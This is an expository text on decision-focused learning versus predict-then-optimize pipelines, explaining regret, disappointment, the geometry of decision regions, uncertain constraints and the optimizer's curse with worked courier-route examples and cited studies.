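# Decision-focused learning versus predict-then-optimize pipelines

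## What is a predict-then-optimize pipeline, and how can it go wrong?

A predict-then-optimize pipeline makes decisions in two steps. First, a statistical model predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times or customer demand. Then an optimization algorithm computes the best decision as if those predictions were true. Such pipelines are standard in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to planning problems. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for that field, lists routing, inventory control, pricing, matching and healthcare operations among their uses.

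Decision-focused learning trains the model in the first step to make predictions that lead to good decisions in the second step, even if those predictions are less accurate than the ones ordinary training would produce by aiming for accuracy. A perfect model would meet both standards, but real models make errors, and the training method determines where those errors fall, usually without anyone choosing it.

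### From features to a realized cost

Suppose a courier company has to get a van from its depot to a customer every morning. Before the van leaves, the dispatcher knows the hour, the weather, whether it is a holiday, and how traffic moved yesterday. These are the features, $x$. The dispatcher does not know how long each stretch of road will take this morning. These travel times, one per stretch, form the cost vector $c$. A model $f$, trained on records of past mornings, predicts them from the features, giving the forecast $\hat{c} = f(x)$.

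The optimizer also needs to know which decisions are possible. For the van, the feasible set $S$ contains every connected route from the depot to the customer. A decision $w$ in $S$ is again a list with one number per road, 1 if the van uses the road and 0 if it does not. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and you get the total time of the route, $c^\top w$. Since $c$ is still unknown, the optimizer works with the forecast and solves

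$$\min_{w \in S} \hat{c}^\top w.$$

Solving the optimization problem with the predicted travel times $\hat{c}$ gives the route $w^*(\hat{c})$. The van drives that route in the actual traffic, and the trip takes $c^\top w^*(\hat{c})$ minutes. The pipeline is the chain $x \to \hat{c} \to w^*(\hat{c}) \to c^\top w^*(\hat{c})$.

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) sets out this version of the problem, in which costs enter linearly and the decision maker knows the feasible set for certain. Much of the later theory keeps these assumptions because, with a linear objective, the expected cost of a route depends only on the average travel time of each road given the features. The spread of the travel times and the correlations between roads don't affect it, so it is enough to predict one number per road.

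When the cost is not linear in the predicted quantity, a correct forecast of the average can lead to a poor decision. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, study a company that orders stock before it knows demand and then pays one penalty for each unit left over and another for each unit short. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a leftover unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 9. If the optimizer treats the average demand of 100 as certain, it orders 100 units, for an expected penalty of 250. Ordering 150 would reduce that to 50. To find the best order, the model has to predict a probability distribution over demand, and the optimizer has to minimize expected cost under that distribution.

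Constraints can be uncertain too. If the forecast treats a closed bridge as open, the optimizer may return a route that no van can drive, and the cost it calculates for that route is meaningless. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) sets this case aside, as does almost all the work it reviews. One way to handle it is to repair the plan afterward. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) assumes a fixed correction rule that turns a planned selection of roads into one that is feasible under the true conditions, and leaves the plan unchanged if it is already feasible. The plan is then evaluated by its cost after correction, including any detour.

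### Regret and disappointment

After the van's trip, the driver might complain that another route would have been quicker, and the customer might complain that the trip took longer than the company had announced. Either complaint can be justified without the other.

To keep them apart, call the cost that the optimizer's own model assigns to the chosen decision the modeled performance, $\hat{c}^\top w^*(\hat{c})$. The cost that the same decision has in the world is the realized performance, $c^\top w^*(\hat{c})$. Then

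$$\text{regret} = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

$$\text{disappointment} = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - \hat{c}^\top w^*(\hat{c}).$$

Regret is how much worse the chosen route turns out to be than the best route available, and it is what the driver complains about. Elmachtoub and Grigas call it the SPO loss, after the initials of their paper's title, and Liu calls it decision loss. Disappointment, which is what the customer notices, is the difference between the chosen route's actual result and its forecast.

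Now let there be just two routes, which truly take 10 and 12 minutes, and consider three forecasts.

| Forecast for routes 1 and 2 | Route chosen | Modeled cost | Realized cost | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | second | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 and 12 | second | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | first | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The middle forecast is exactly right about the route the van takes and wrong only about the route it avoids. The company will log a forecast of 12 minutes and a trip of 12 minutes, so checking forecasts against trips won't reveal that the van loses two minutes every morning. The last forecast describes traffic far less accurately, with a squared error of 181 against 10 and 9 for the other two, but it is the only one that puts the van on the faster route.

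The independence goes beyond these three cases. Multiply every number in a forecast by the same positive factor and the ranking of the routes stays as it was, so the decision and the regret stay as they were too; Elmachtoub and Grigas point out this property of their loss. But the modeled cost grows or shrinks with the factor. A forecast of 100 and 200 minutes also picks the first route, with no regret and a disappointment of −90. (Regret cannot fall below zero. Disappointment can, and the customer is then pleasantly surprised.) A little algebra ties the two quantities together:

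$$\text{disappointment} = \text{regret} + \left( c^\top w^*(c) - \hat{c}^\top w^*(\hat{c}) \right).$$

The term in brackets is the true cost of the best route minus the modeled cost of the chosen route. In the second row of the table, it equals −2 and cancels the regret. A method that lowers regret but does not constrain this term can therefore raise or lower disappointment.

Even if the van takes the fastest route, disappointment matters when somebody uses the modeled cost for something other than choosing between the two routes, such as telling the customer when to be at home, setting a budget, or deciding whether to send the van at all. Hospitals have this problem with surgery schedules. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) measures disappointment as how far the actual cost exceeds the modeled cost, as a percentage of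 the modeled cost. In the worst cases of one test instance, disappointment exceeded 100% for the schedule from the ordinary expected-cost model, so the actual cost was more than double what a manager would have planned for. More cautious models, which guard against bad outcomes or against errors in the assumed probabilities, gave smaller disappointments.

In practice travel times vary from one morning to the next, so both measures become averages. A forecaster who knows the true average time of every road still has some regret in hindsight, because the usually slower route is faster on some mornings, but the disappointments cancel out over time. With an imperfect model they generally do not cancel, because choosing the route with the shortest predicted time tends to select routes whose times the model has underestimated. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*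 (2025) describes the resulting gap between predicted and true value, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), Raeth and Ludwig compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on tasks such as protecting crops from frost and committing wind power to the grid. They scored each forecast on the average cost of the decisions it led to and on its "cost gap", the absolute value of the average disappointment. They consider a forecast good if it keeps both small. Forecasts that scored better on standard measures of quality did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for such tasks, so they constructed plausible ones themselves. The study is therefore better evidence that rankings can change than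 of how much a real farmer would save.

The word "disappointment" has other meanings in this literature. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) defines it as the probability that the cost exceeds its prediction, so a model with frequent small overruns scores worse than one with rare large overruns. From here on, it means a difference in cost.

### What decision-focused learning changes

Prediction-focused training picks the model with the smallest average error on past data, for instance the smallest squared error $\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert^2$. This error doesn't depend on the feasible set $S$, so a three-minute error on a road that no sensible route uses counts as much as a three-minute error on a road that determines which route is best. Decision-focused learning replaces this training loss with regret, or with a surrogate that is easier to minimize. After training, the pipeline runs as before.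 The model predicts $\hat{c}$ from the features, and the same optimizer returns the decision with the lowest modeled cost.

Wind power shows why the choice of loss can matter. When the wind gets too strong, turbines shut down for safety and their output drops from its peak to zero. An operator who has promised full power for that hour pays the largest penalty. Raeth and Ludwig (2026) point out in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* that standard training losses weight situations by how common they are in the data. Shutdowns are rare, so they have little influence on training. A loss based on the cost of decisions gives more weight to situations where mistakes are expensive.

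In a small example from Elmachtoub and Grigas, a van chooses between two roads using a single feature $x$ that runs from 0 to 2. The true travel times follow curves, but the model can fit only one straight line per road to 20 past observations, and the van switches roads where the lines cross. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross at the wrong value of $x$, so the pipeline picks the slower road for a whole range of $x$. Lines fitted to minimize regret "do not remotely approximate the data", as Elmachtoub and Grigas put it, but they lead to the right choice on all 20 observations.

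Many other pairs of lines would have the same regret loss, provided they cross between $x = 0.8$ and $x = 0.9$ and the correct road is modeled as cheaper on each side of the crossing. The regret loss doesn't determine the height of the lines, so the modeled cost of the chosen road is arbitrary. Elmachtoub and Grigas mention the obvious fix of training on a mixture of regret and squared error.

The idea behind decision-focused learning is older than the name. Donti and colleagues credit a finance paper by Yoshua Bengio, published nearly 20 years earlier, as a predecessor in spirit. Bengio tuned a neural network that predicted prices according to the returns of the trading strategy that used it. Elmachtoub and Grigas point to 2009 work by Kao and colleagues on quadratic problems without constraints. The current line of research dates from 2017, when Donti's group and Elmachtoub and Grigas published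 independently. Donti and colleagues trained models through the optimizer on inventory, power-grid and battery-storage problems, and called the approach task-based learning. Elmachtoub and Grigas worked on problems with linear objectives and called their approach smart predict-then-optimize. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) extended the approach to combinatorial problems, in which the decision is a choice among discrete options such as matchings, and called its framework decision-focused learning.

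The field has no settled vocabulary. Sadana, Chenreddy and Delage (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, collected about a dozen labels for the wider field, from "prescriptive optimization" to "end-to-end learning", and grouped them under "contextual optimization". Some authors instead contrast "sequential" with "integrated" learning and optimization. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains that the first term refers to predict-then-optimize and the second to decision-focused learning. These terms can mislead, because a decision-focused pipeline integrates the two steps in training but still predicts first and optimizes second when it runs.

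### Taking the modeled optimum, or stopping short of it

The pipeline still chooses whichever option looks best in the model, however the model was trained. Mild optimization means deliberately stopping short of that option. Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing about advanced AI systems, describe the aim as reaching a goal "pretty well" with plans that are not "maximally clever". One proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top-ranked actions.

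Such restraint always gives up modeled value, so it needs a justification. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia page on AI alignment, argues that very strong optimization puts stress on whatever flaws a system has. In a predict-then-optimize pipeline, those flaws are prediction errors, and decision-focused learning trains the model to avoid the errors that lead to bad decisions. Low regret on past data is a reason to think the modeled optimum is safe to take. But the optimizer can also reach decisions unlike any in the records, and training has not checked the regret or the disappointment for those decisions.

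## How does a prediction error become a worse decision?

In the two-route example, the forecast with by far the largest squared error was the only one that put the van on the faster route. We can plot each forecast and the truth as points, with the time of route 1 on the horizontal axis and the time of route 2 on the vertical axis. Route 1 is faster above the diagonal, and route 2 is faster below it, so the van's route depends only on which side of the diagonal the forecast falls. The forecast (1, 2) lies above the diagonal, as does the truth, (10, 12), while the forecasts (11, 9) and (13, 12) lie below it.

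Suppose two routes actually take 10 and 12 minutes. A forecast of 1 and 2 minutes is too low by 9 and 10 minutes, but those errors nearly cancel when the routes are compared, so the predicted difference is off by only 1 minute and the ranking is still correct. A forecast of 11 and 9 minutes has errors of only 1 and 3 minutes, but they are in opposite directions and shift the difference by 4 minutes. This reverses the ranking because the true difference is only 2 minutes.

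### Regions and walls

The same picture holds for linear problems with many more options. The feasible set $S$ of a linear program is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and at least one corner always attains the lowest cost. Each corner $w_j$ therefore has a region of cost vectors for which it is the best decision:

$$N_j = \{\, c : c^\top w_j \le c^\top w_k \text{ for every corner } w_k \,\}.$$

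Together these regions fill the space of cost vectors, with walls between them. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, note that two regions share a wall exactly when an edge of the feasible set connects their corners. The same geometry applies to whole-number decisions, such as whether to use a road, because a linear cost has the same minimum over a finite list of options as over the polytope those options span.

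If a prediction error leaves the forecast in the same region as the truth, the decision is still optimal and the regret is zero, however large the error. If the error moves the forecast into another region, the decision switches to another corner. Liu describes the task as a form of classification in which the model assigns each situation to a corner and some mistakes are worse than others. In the simplest case, where the feasible set is an interval of length one and the true cost is either −1 or +1, Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that regret is exactly the 0-1 loss of binary classification, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

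The regions are cones, meaning that if a cost vector lies in a region, so does every positive multiple of it. This is the geometric reason regret doesn't depend on the scale of a prediction. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) points out that regret also doesn't change when an error raises the cost of every feasible decision equally. Suppose the model overestimates the travel time on every road out of the depot by five minutes. Each route uses exactly one of those roads, so every route looks five minutes longer and their ranking stays the same.

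Inside a region, changing the forecast doesn't change the decision, so regret stays constant and jumps only at the walls between regions. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is a problem for training. Suppose three routes have true times of 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and the forecasts are $10$, $12 - t$ and $15 - 2t$, so that the error grows with $t$. Until $t$ reaches 2, the van takes the first route and the regret is 0. Between 2 and 3, it takes the second route and the regret is 2. Beyond 3, it takes the third route and the regret is 5.

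Along any such line, regret can only stay level or rise. Liu's proof is short. Let the forecast be $c + t\Delta$, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the decisions for a smaller multiple $s$ and a larger multiple $t$ of the same error. Each decision is the best one under its own forecast, so

$$(c + s\Delta)^\top (w_t - w_s) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (c + t\Delta)^\top (w_t - w_s) \le 0.$$

Subtracting the inequalities shows that $\Delta^\top (w_t - w_s)$ cannot be positive. The first inequality then gives $c^\top (w_t - w_s) \ge 0$, so making an error larger in the same direction never lowers the true cost of the decision. But the result doesn't rank errors that point in different directions, which are the ones a modeler usually has to compare.

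Unlike squared error, regret can also change when the forecast and the truth are swapped. If the true times are (10, 12) and the forecast is (13, 12), the van loses 2 minutes. If the true times are (13, 12) and the forecast is (10, 12), it loses 1 minute.

### How far away is the nearest wall?

For a forecast $\hat{c}$ whose best corner is $w_j$, Liu gives the distance to the nearest wall as

$$\min_{k \ne j} \frac{\hat{c}^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert}.$$

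To find how far a forecast is from the boundary where the chosen decision and a competitor tie, divide the chosen decision's modeled lead by the distance between the two decisions. For the forecast of 13 and 12 minutes, the lead is one minute. The decisions are the lists (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the boundary is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, away from the forecast.

A modeler can use this distance to judge where more data could matter. Suppose the true average cost vector lies, with high confidence, within a radius $r$ of the forecast. If $r$ is smaller than the distance to the nearest wall, every plausible cost vector leads to the same decision, so more observations would improve the forecast without changing what the van does. In a toy example of Liu's, one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$ that runs from 0 to 8. The better route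 changes near $x = 1$. Observations beyond $x = 4$ improve the fit where the decision is already clear, so if the number of observations is limited, it is better to take them between 0 and 2.

A related rule uses the error in each option's total cost instead of the error in the cost vector. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026), which deals with sequences of decisions under changing costs, proves that if every option's predicted total cost is within $\varepsilon$ of its true cost, regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound is twice the error because the model may underestimate the chosen option's cost by $\varepsilon$ and overestimate the best option's cost by $\varepsilon$. If the best option's true cost is lower than that of every inferior corner by more than $2\varepsilon$, these errors cannot reverse the order, and regret is zero. The two routes of 10 and 12 minutes are 2 minutes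 apart, so the van takes the faster one whenever both forecasts are off by less than a minute.

Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, so Zhao and colleagues estimate a comparable quantity from held-out data. For each past forecast, they compute an upper bound on its regret, and they pick a threshold $\eta$ that, say, 95% of these bounds stay below. If new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the regret of a new decision stays below $\eta$ with a probability of at least 95%. When the chosen corner beats its closest competitor by $\Gamma$ in the model, the limit on regret drops from $\eta$ to $\eta - 2\Gamma$, or to zero if that is negative. With a threshold of 5 minutes and a lead of 2 minutes, the limit is 1 minute. The 95% is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for snowy mornings alone.

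### A bound on regret

Write $\hat{w}$ for the decision that the forecast leads to and $w^*$ for the best decision under the true costs. Then

$$c^\top(\hat{w} - w^*) = (c - \hat{c})^\top(\hat{w} - w^*) + \hat{c}^\top(\hat{w} - w^*).$$

The last term is never positive, because $\hat{w}$ has the lowest cost under the forecast. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. The product that remains is at most the length of one vector times the length of the other, which gives

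$$\text{regret} \le \lVert c - \hat{c} \rVert \cdot \lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert.$$

Regret is at most the prediction error times the distance between the two decisions. Here is the bound for the three earlier forecasts and for one that barely crosses the diagonal. The true times are still 10 and 12 minutes.

| Forecast | Length of error | Distance between decisions | Bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
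| 11 and 9 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 2 |
| 13 and 12 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 13.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.01 and 10.99 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2 |

The bound is nearly exact in the last row, where the error is about the smallest that can switch the decision. Any larger error makes it loose. Part of the slack is the term that the proof drops, the margin by which the wrong route looks better in the model. The bound grows with this margin, but the decision is equally bad whether the margin is large or small. The rest of the slack comes from error parallel to the boundary between the two decisions, such as a delay common to both routes, which lengthens the error vector without changing the decision.

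The distance between the chosen decision and the best one cannot be calculated until the true costs are known, so theorists often replace it with the largest distance between any two feasible decisions. For the forecast of 1 and 2 minutes, this raises the bound from 0 to 19.

The bound guarantees that a sufficiently accurate model makes good decisions. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, state that average regret is at most a constant times the average length of the error, so halving that average length halves the upper bound on average regret.

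### Average regret grows with the square of a small error

In most problems average regret falls faster than that. Let $D$ be the average time of route 1 minus the average time of route 2, given what the dispatcher knows on a particular morning. Suppose $D$ varies from morning to morning and is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and suppose the model always overestimates it by a constant $b$. The van takes the wrong route only when $D$ lies between $-b$ and 0, because only then does the error change the sign. That happens with probability $b/2$. On those mornings the van loses $|D|$, which averages $b/2$. The average regret is therefore

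$$\frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{b}{2} = \frac{b^2}{4}.$$

The average regret is 0.0025 for an error of 0.1 and 0.01 for an error of 0.2. It quadruples because doubling the error doubles both the frequency of wrong choices and the average regret of each one. The bound from the previous section, applied to this difference, allows a regret of 0.1 for an error of 0.1, forty times the actual average.

Errors of opposite sign don't cancel. If the model overestimates $D$ by 0.1 on half the mornings and underestimates it by 0.1 on the other half, independently of $D$, the average regret is still 0.0025, because both kinds of error lead to wrong choices.

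Hu and colleagues use nearly the same example, but their decision is a number between −1 and 1, so switching changes it by 2 instead of 1. A shift of $\theta$ in their model increases the decision loss by $\theta^2/2$, twice as much.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove the general version. They write the prediction error as $\varepsilon h(q)$, where $q$ is the true average cost vector given the features, $h$ is the pattern of the error and $\varepsilon$ its size. For small $\varepsilon$, the average regret beyond what even a perfect forecast of $q$ would leave is approximately

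$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \sum_{\text{walls } W} \int_W p(q)\, \lVert d_W \rVert \left( n_W^\top h(q) \right)^2 dq.$$

Three quantities appear under the integral. The density $p(q)$ measures how often the true average costs fall right at the wall. The length $\lVert d_W \rVert$ is the size of the switch, meaning the distance between the corners on either side of the wall. The squared term contains only the part of the error that points straight across the wall, so error along the wall does not enter the formula. The example with $D$ has a single wall, with density 1/2, a switch of size 1 and an error of $b$ across it, so the formula gives $b^2/4$.

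The proof applies the one-dimensional calculation at every point of every wall. Near where several walls meet, an error can move the forecast into any of several regions, but cost vectors that close are so rare that they contribute only on the order of $\varepsilon^3$.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested the law numerically, using a triangle, a pentagon and a cube as feasible sets. They drew two million cost vectors and added errors ranging in size from 1/512 to 1/2. A quadratic law appears as a straight line with slope 2 on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the estimated slopes ranged from 1.980 to 2.016. The curves departed from the quadratic for larger errors, as expected for a result about small errors.

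They also applied the formula to a battery that buys and sells electricity at California prices, with a schedule based on randomly generated price scenarios. They compared two scenario generators with equal total variance. One moves all 24 hourly prices up or down together, and the other moves evening and night prices in opposite directions. A battery earns money from price differences, so a common shift hardly affects its schedule. Generating more scenarios where the variation changes the best schedule cut regret by 30.8% compared with an equal split. The two generators differ unusually clearly in this respect, so the figure is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting savings elsewhere.

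For small errors, then, average regret is a weighted squared error. The weight is zero away from the walls and for errors parallel to them.

The law also holds only if the true average costs are spread smoothly around the walls. Suppose $D$ is always either −0.1 or 0.1, with equal odds. A constant error of 0.09 then causes no loss, because it never changes the sign of the prediction. An error of 0.11 makes the prediction positive even when $D$ is −0.1, so the van makes the wrong choice on half of all mornings and loses 0.05 on average, about 16 times as much as in the uniform case.

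Hu and colleagues capture such differences with a margin condition. Let $\Delta$ be the true lead of the best corner over the best inferior one. The condition requires the probability that $0 < \Delta < \delta$ to shrink at least as fast as $\delta^\alpha$. Average regret then shrinks roughly like the error to the power $1 + \alpha$, provided large errors are sufficiently rare. The smooth case has $\alpha = 1$, so regret shrinks roughly like the square of the error. With $\alpha = 0$, the condition doesn't restrict near-ties, and only the linear bound remains. If the lead never falls below some fixed positive amount, sufficiently small errors cause no regret.

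Liu emphasizes that the margin condition concerns average costs given the features, not the costs on a single day. The condition can hold comfortably even when traffic is very noisy, as long as one route is clearly faster on average in most kinds of weather.

### When the mean is the wrong thing to predict

So far we have assumed that the best forecast is the average cost, which depends on the cost being linear. The assumption fails in the stock-ordering problem from the previous section, which operations researchers call the newsvendor problem. Each missing unit costs 9 and each leftover unit costs 1.

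To find the best order, consider adding one more unit. Let $F(w)$ be the probability that demand is at most the current order $w$. With that probability the extra unit is left over and costs 1. Otherwise it prevents a shortage and saves 9. Ordering more pays until the two balance:

$$1 \cdot F(w) = 9 \cdot (1 - F(w)), \quad \text{so} \quad F(w) = 0.9.$$

The right order is the 90th percentile of demand, which is 140 units if demand is uniform between 50 and 150. A company that predicts average demand perfectly and orders that average, 100 units, pays an expected penalty of 125, almost three times the 45 it would pay if it ordered 140.

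For a single product, training the model to predict the 90th percentile instead of the mean fixes the problem without changing the optimizer. For several products, however, Liu reports counterexamples by Er and Liu in which no single forecast of the uncertain quantities leads the optimizer to the best decision. One reason such a forecast may not exist is that a few numbers generally can't determine a decision made up of many. The model then has to predict the whole distribution, which takes much more computation.

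### Uncertain constraints

An error in a constraint does a different kind of damage, because it can make the plan infeasible. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kilograms and the dispatcher loads parcels that weigh 1,000 kilograms in total on average. The plan is feasible at the average weight, but if the actual weight varies symmetrically around it, the van is overloaded on about half of all mornings, even though the forecast of the average was perfect. Liu concludes that the plan has to be feasible in every scenario, or at least with a high probability, and that planning for the average can't ensure either.

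Optimization makes errors in predicted constraints more harmful, because the cheapest plan usually uses up whatever the constraints allow. An error in the objective does no harm until it is large enough to change the chosen plan. But when a constraint is tight, even the smallest error in the wrong direction makes the plan infeasible, while an error in the other direction only makes it more cautious than necessary. Squared error penalizes these two errors equally when they are the same size.

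*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on three problems. Two are knapsack problems, in which the optimizer picks the most valuable selection from 50 items without exceeding three capacity limits. The model predicts the items' weights in one version and the capacity limits in the other. In the third, a factory buys ore from ten suppliers to make brass, and the model predicts how much copper and zinc each supplier's ore contains.

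They compared training on squared error with their own method, which combines a penalty for plans that violate the true constraints with a penalty for predicted constraints that rule out the truly best plan. The table shows their method with 80% of the weight on avoiding infeasible plans. Regret is a share of the best achievable value or cost, averaged over the feasible plans only.

| Problem | Infeasible plans, squared error | Regret, squared error | Infeasible plans, combined penalties | Regret, combined penalties |
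|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, unknown weights | 33.5% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| Knapsack, unknown limits | 58.8% | 17.1% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| Brass production | 53.2% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 48.6% |

In the last two problems, ensuring feasibility makes decisions much worse. A model trained only for feasibility could predict limits so low that the knapsack stays empty, which is feasible but useless. A model that gives feasibility too little priority produces infeasible plans. When the item weights were unknown, an older method that Mandi and colleagues tested produced infeasible plans in 99.6% of cases, yet its average regret on the few feasible plans was zero. Regret in such problems is therefore hard to interpret without the infeasibility rate.

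Predicted constraints can also be so tight that they exclude the best plan. *Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs* (2026) reports that standard predictors very often exclude the true optimum. Requiring the predicted constraints to allow the known best decisions during training kept the optimum available much more often, and more data increased how often it did.

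With a fixed repair rule like the one in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, regret is again a single measure, the cost of the repaired plan minus the cost of the best plan under the true conditions. The regret from a prediction error then depends on the repair. For example, an overloaded van adds little regret if it can leave one parcel for the afternoon, but much more if it has to turn back halfway and lose the morning.

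## Why does the chosen decision look better in the model than it turns out?

The optimizer's curse makes the chosen route look faster than it is, even if the forecast for every route is right on average.

Suppose two routes both take 12 minutes on average. The forecast for each is either 2 minutes too low or 2 minutes too high, with equal odds and independently of the other, so neither forecast is biased. The van takes the route with the lower forecast, and the company announces that forecast as the travel time. It announces 14 minutes only when both forecasts are too high, which happens on a quarter of mornings, and 10 minutes otherwise. The average announcement is therefore 11 minutes for a trip that takes 12. Regret is zero because the routes are equally fast, but the average disappointment is one minute.

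James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They show that even if the estimate of every option is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true values are, someone who always takes the option with the best estimate should still expect to be disappointed. Their examples involve maximizing value instead of minimizing cost, which only reverses the signs. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the main ones.

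### The proof

Let $c_i$ be the true average time of route $i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ its forecast. The minimum of several numbers is a concave function of them, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most the function of the averages. So

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat{c}_i\right] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_i] = \min_i c_i.$$

The left side is the average modeled cost of the chosen route, and the right side is the true cost of the fastest route. The inequality also follows without the theorem, because the lowest forecast is never higher than the forecast for the truly fastest route, which is right on average. The two sides are equal only if the truly fastest route always has the lowest forecast.

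The first section split disappointment into regret plus the true cost of the best route minus the modeled cost of the chosen one. Jensen's inequality shows that this difference is never negative on average, so with unbiased forecasts

$$\text{average disappointment} \ge \text{average regret} \ge 0.$$

The same argument works for any feasible set and linear cost, with $\hat{c}^\top w$ in place of $\hat{c}_i$. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the argument to decisions that minimize average cost over past data.

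### How large is the bias?

Take $n$ equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If $F$ is the probability that one estimate stays below $v$, then the probability that all of them do is $F(v)^n$. With $f$ as the density of a single estimate, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

$$\int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v) \, dv.$$

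| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disappointment | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

If ten routes all take 12 minutes and the forecasts have a standard error of 2 minutes, the best-looking route appears to take about 8.9 minutes on average. The bias grows slowly with the number of options, $n$. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations of the forecast error, which is less than 5.3 standard deviations even for a million options.

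Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options whose true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. Their original article understated the results because of a faulty simulation, and their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Probability of the best choice |
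|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The inequality from the proof shows that 0.22 is too small for the average disappointment at a separation of 1. The decision maker chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so average regret is at least 0.27, and average disappointment can't be smaller than average regret.

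Errors that the options share also reduce the bias. If both routes in the opening example start on the same road and all the uncertainty is about that road, the forecasts are either both too low or both too high. The company then announces 10 minutes half the time and 14 minutes the other half, which is right on average. For equally good options with normal errors and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the figures in the first table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves them. Routes through a city share many roads, so a thousand routes produce less disappointment than a thousand independent estimates would.

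### Shrinking the estimates

To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what the decision maker knew beforehand. This requires a prior, which describes how the true values vary across options, and a noise model, which describes how far estimates fall from the truth. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior mean of each option, which is its average true value given its estimate, and the decision maker ranks the options by this value.

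If the true times are normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the forecast errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

$$\tilde{c}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} (\hat{c}_i - m).$$

The fraction is the share of forecast variance that comes from real differences between routes. When those differences and the noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so the correction moves every forecast halfway toward the prior mean. With a prior mean of 12 minutes, a forecast of 8 becomes 10.

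Suppose the true times of ten routes vary around 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, and the forecast errors also have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest forecast is then 7.6 minutes on average, but the route with that forecast takes 9.8 minutes on average, so the average disappointment is 2.2 minutes. Moving every forecast halfway toward 12 minutes raises the lowest one to 9.8 minutes on average, which removes the average disappointment. The correction doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the van still takes the same route. Its average regret is still 0.9 minutes, because the fastest of the ten routes takes 8.9 minutes on average.

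A posterior mean stays right on average after the option with the lowest forecast is chosen, but an unbiased estimate doesn't. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the errors that could have occurred for a given true time, and choosing the lowest forecast favors some of those errors over others. A posterior mean is right on average over all the true times that could lie behind a given set of forecasts. Once the forecasts are known, the choice adds no further information about the true times, so it can't introduce a bias. This holds for any rule that chooses based on the forecasts alone, including a quantilizer's random draw from the top-ranked options.

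Shrinkage can change the decision when some forecasts are noisier than others. Suppose the prior mean is still 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2. Route A has a forecast of 8 minutes with a standard error of 4, and route B has a forecast of 10 minutes with a standard error of 1. The formula keeps a fifth of A's advantage over the prior mean, which gives 11.2 minutes, and four fifths of B's, which gives 10.4. The correction therefore moves the van from route A to route B. If the prior and the noise model are right, choosing by the corrected forecasts also lowers the average travel time as far as these forecasts allow.

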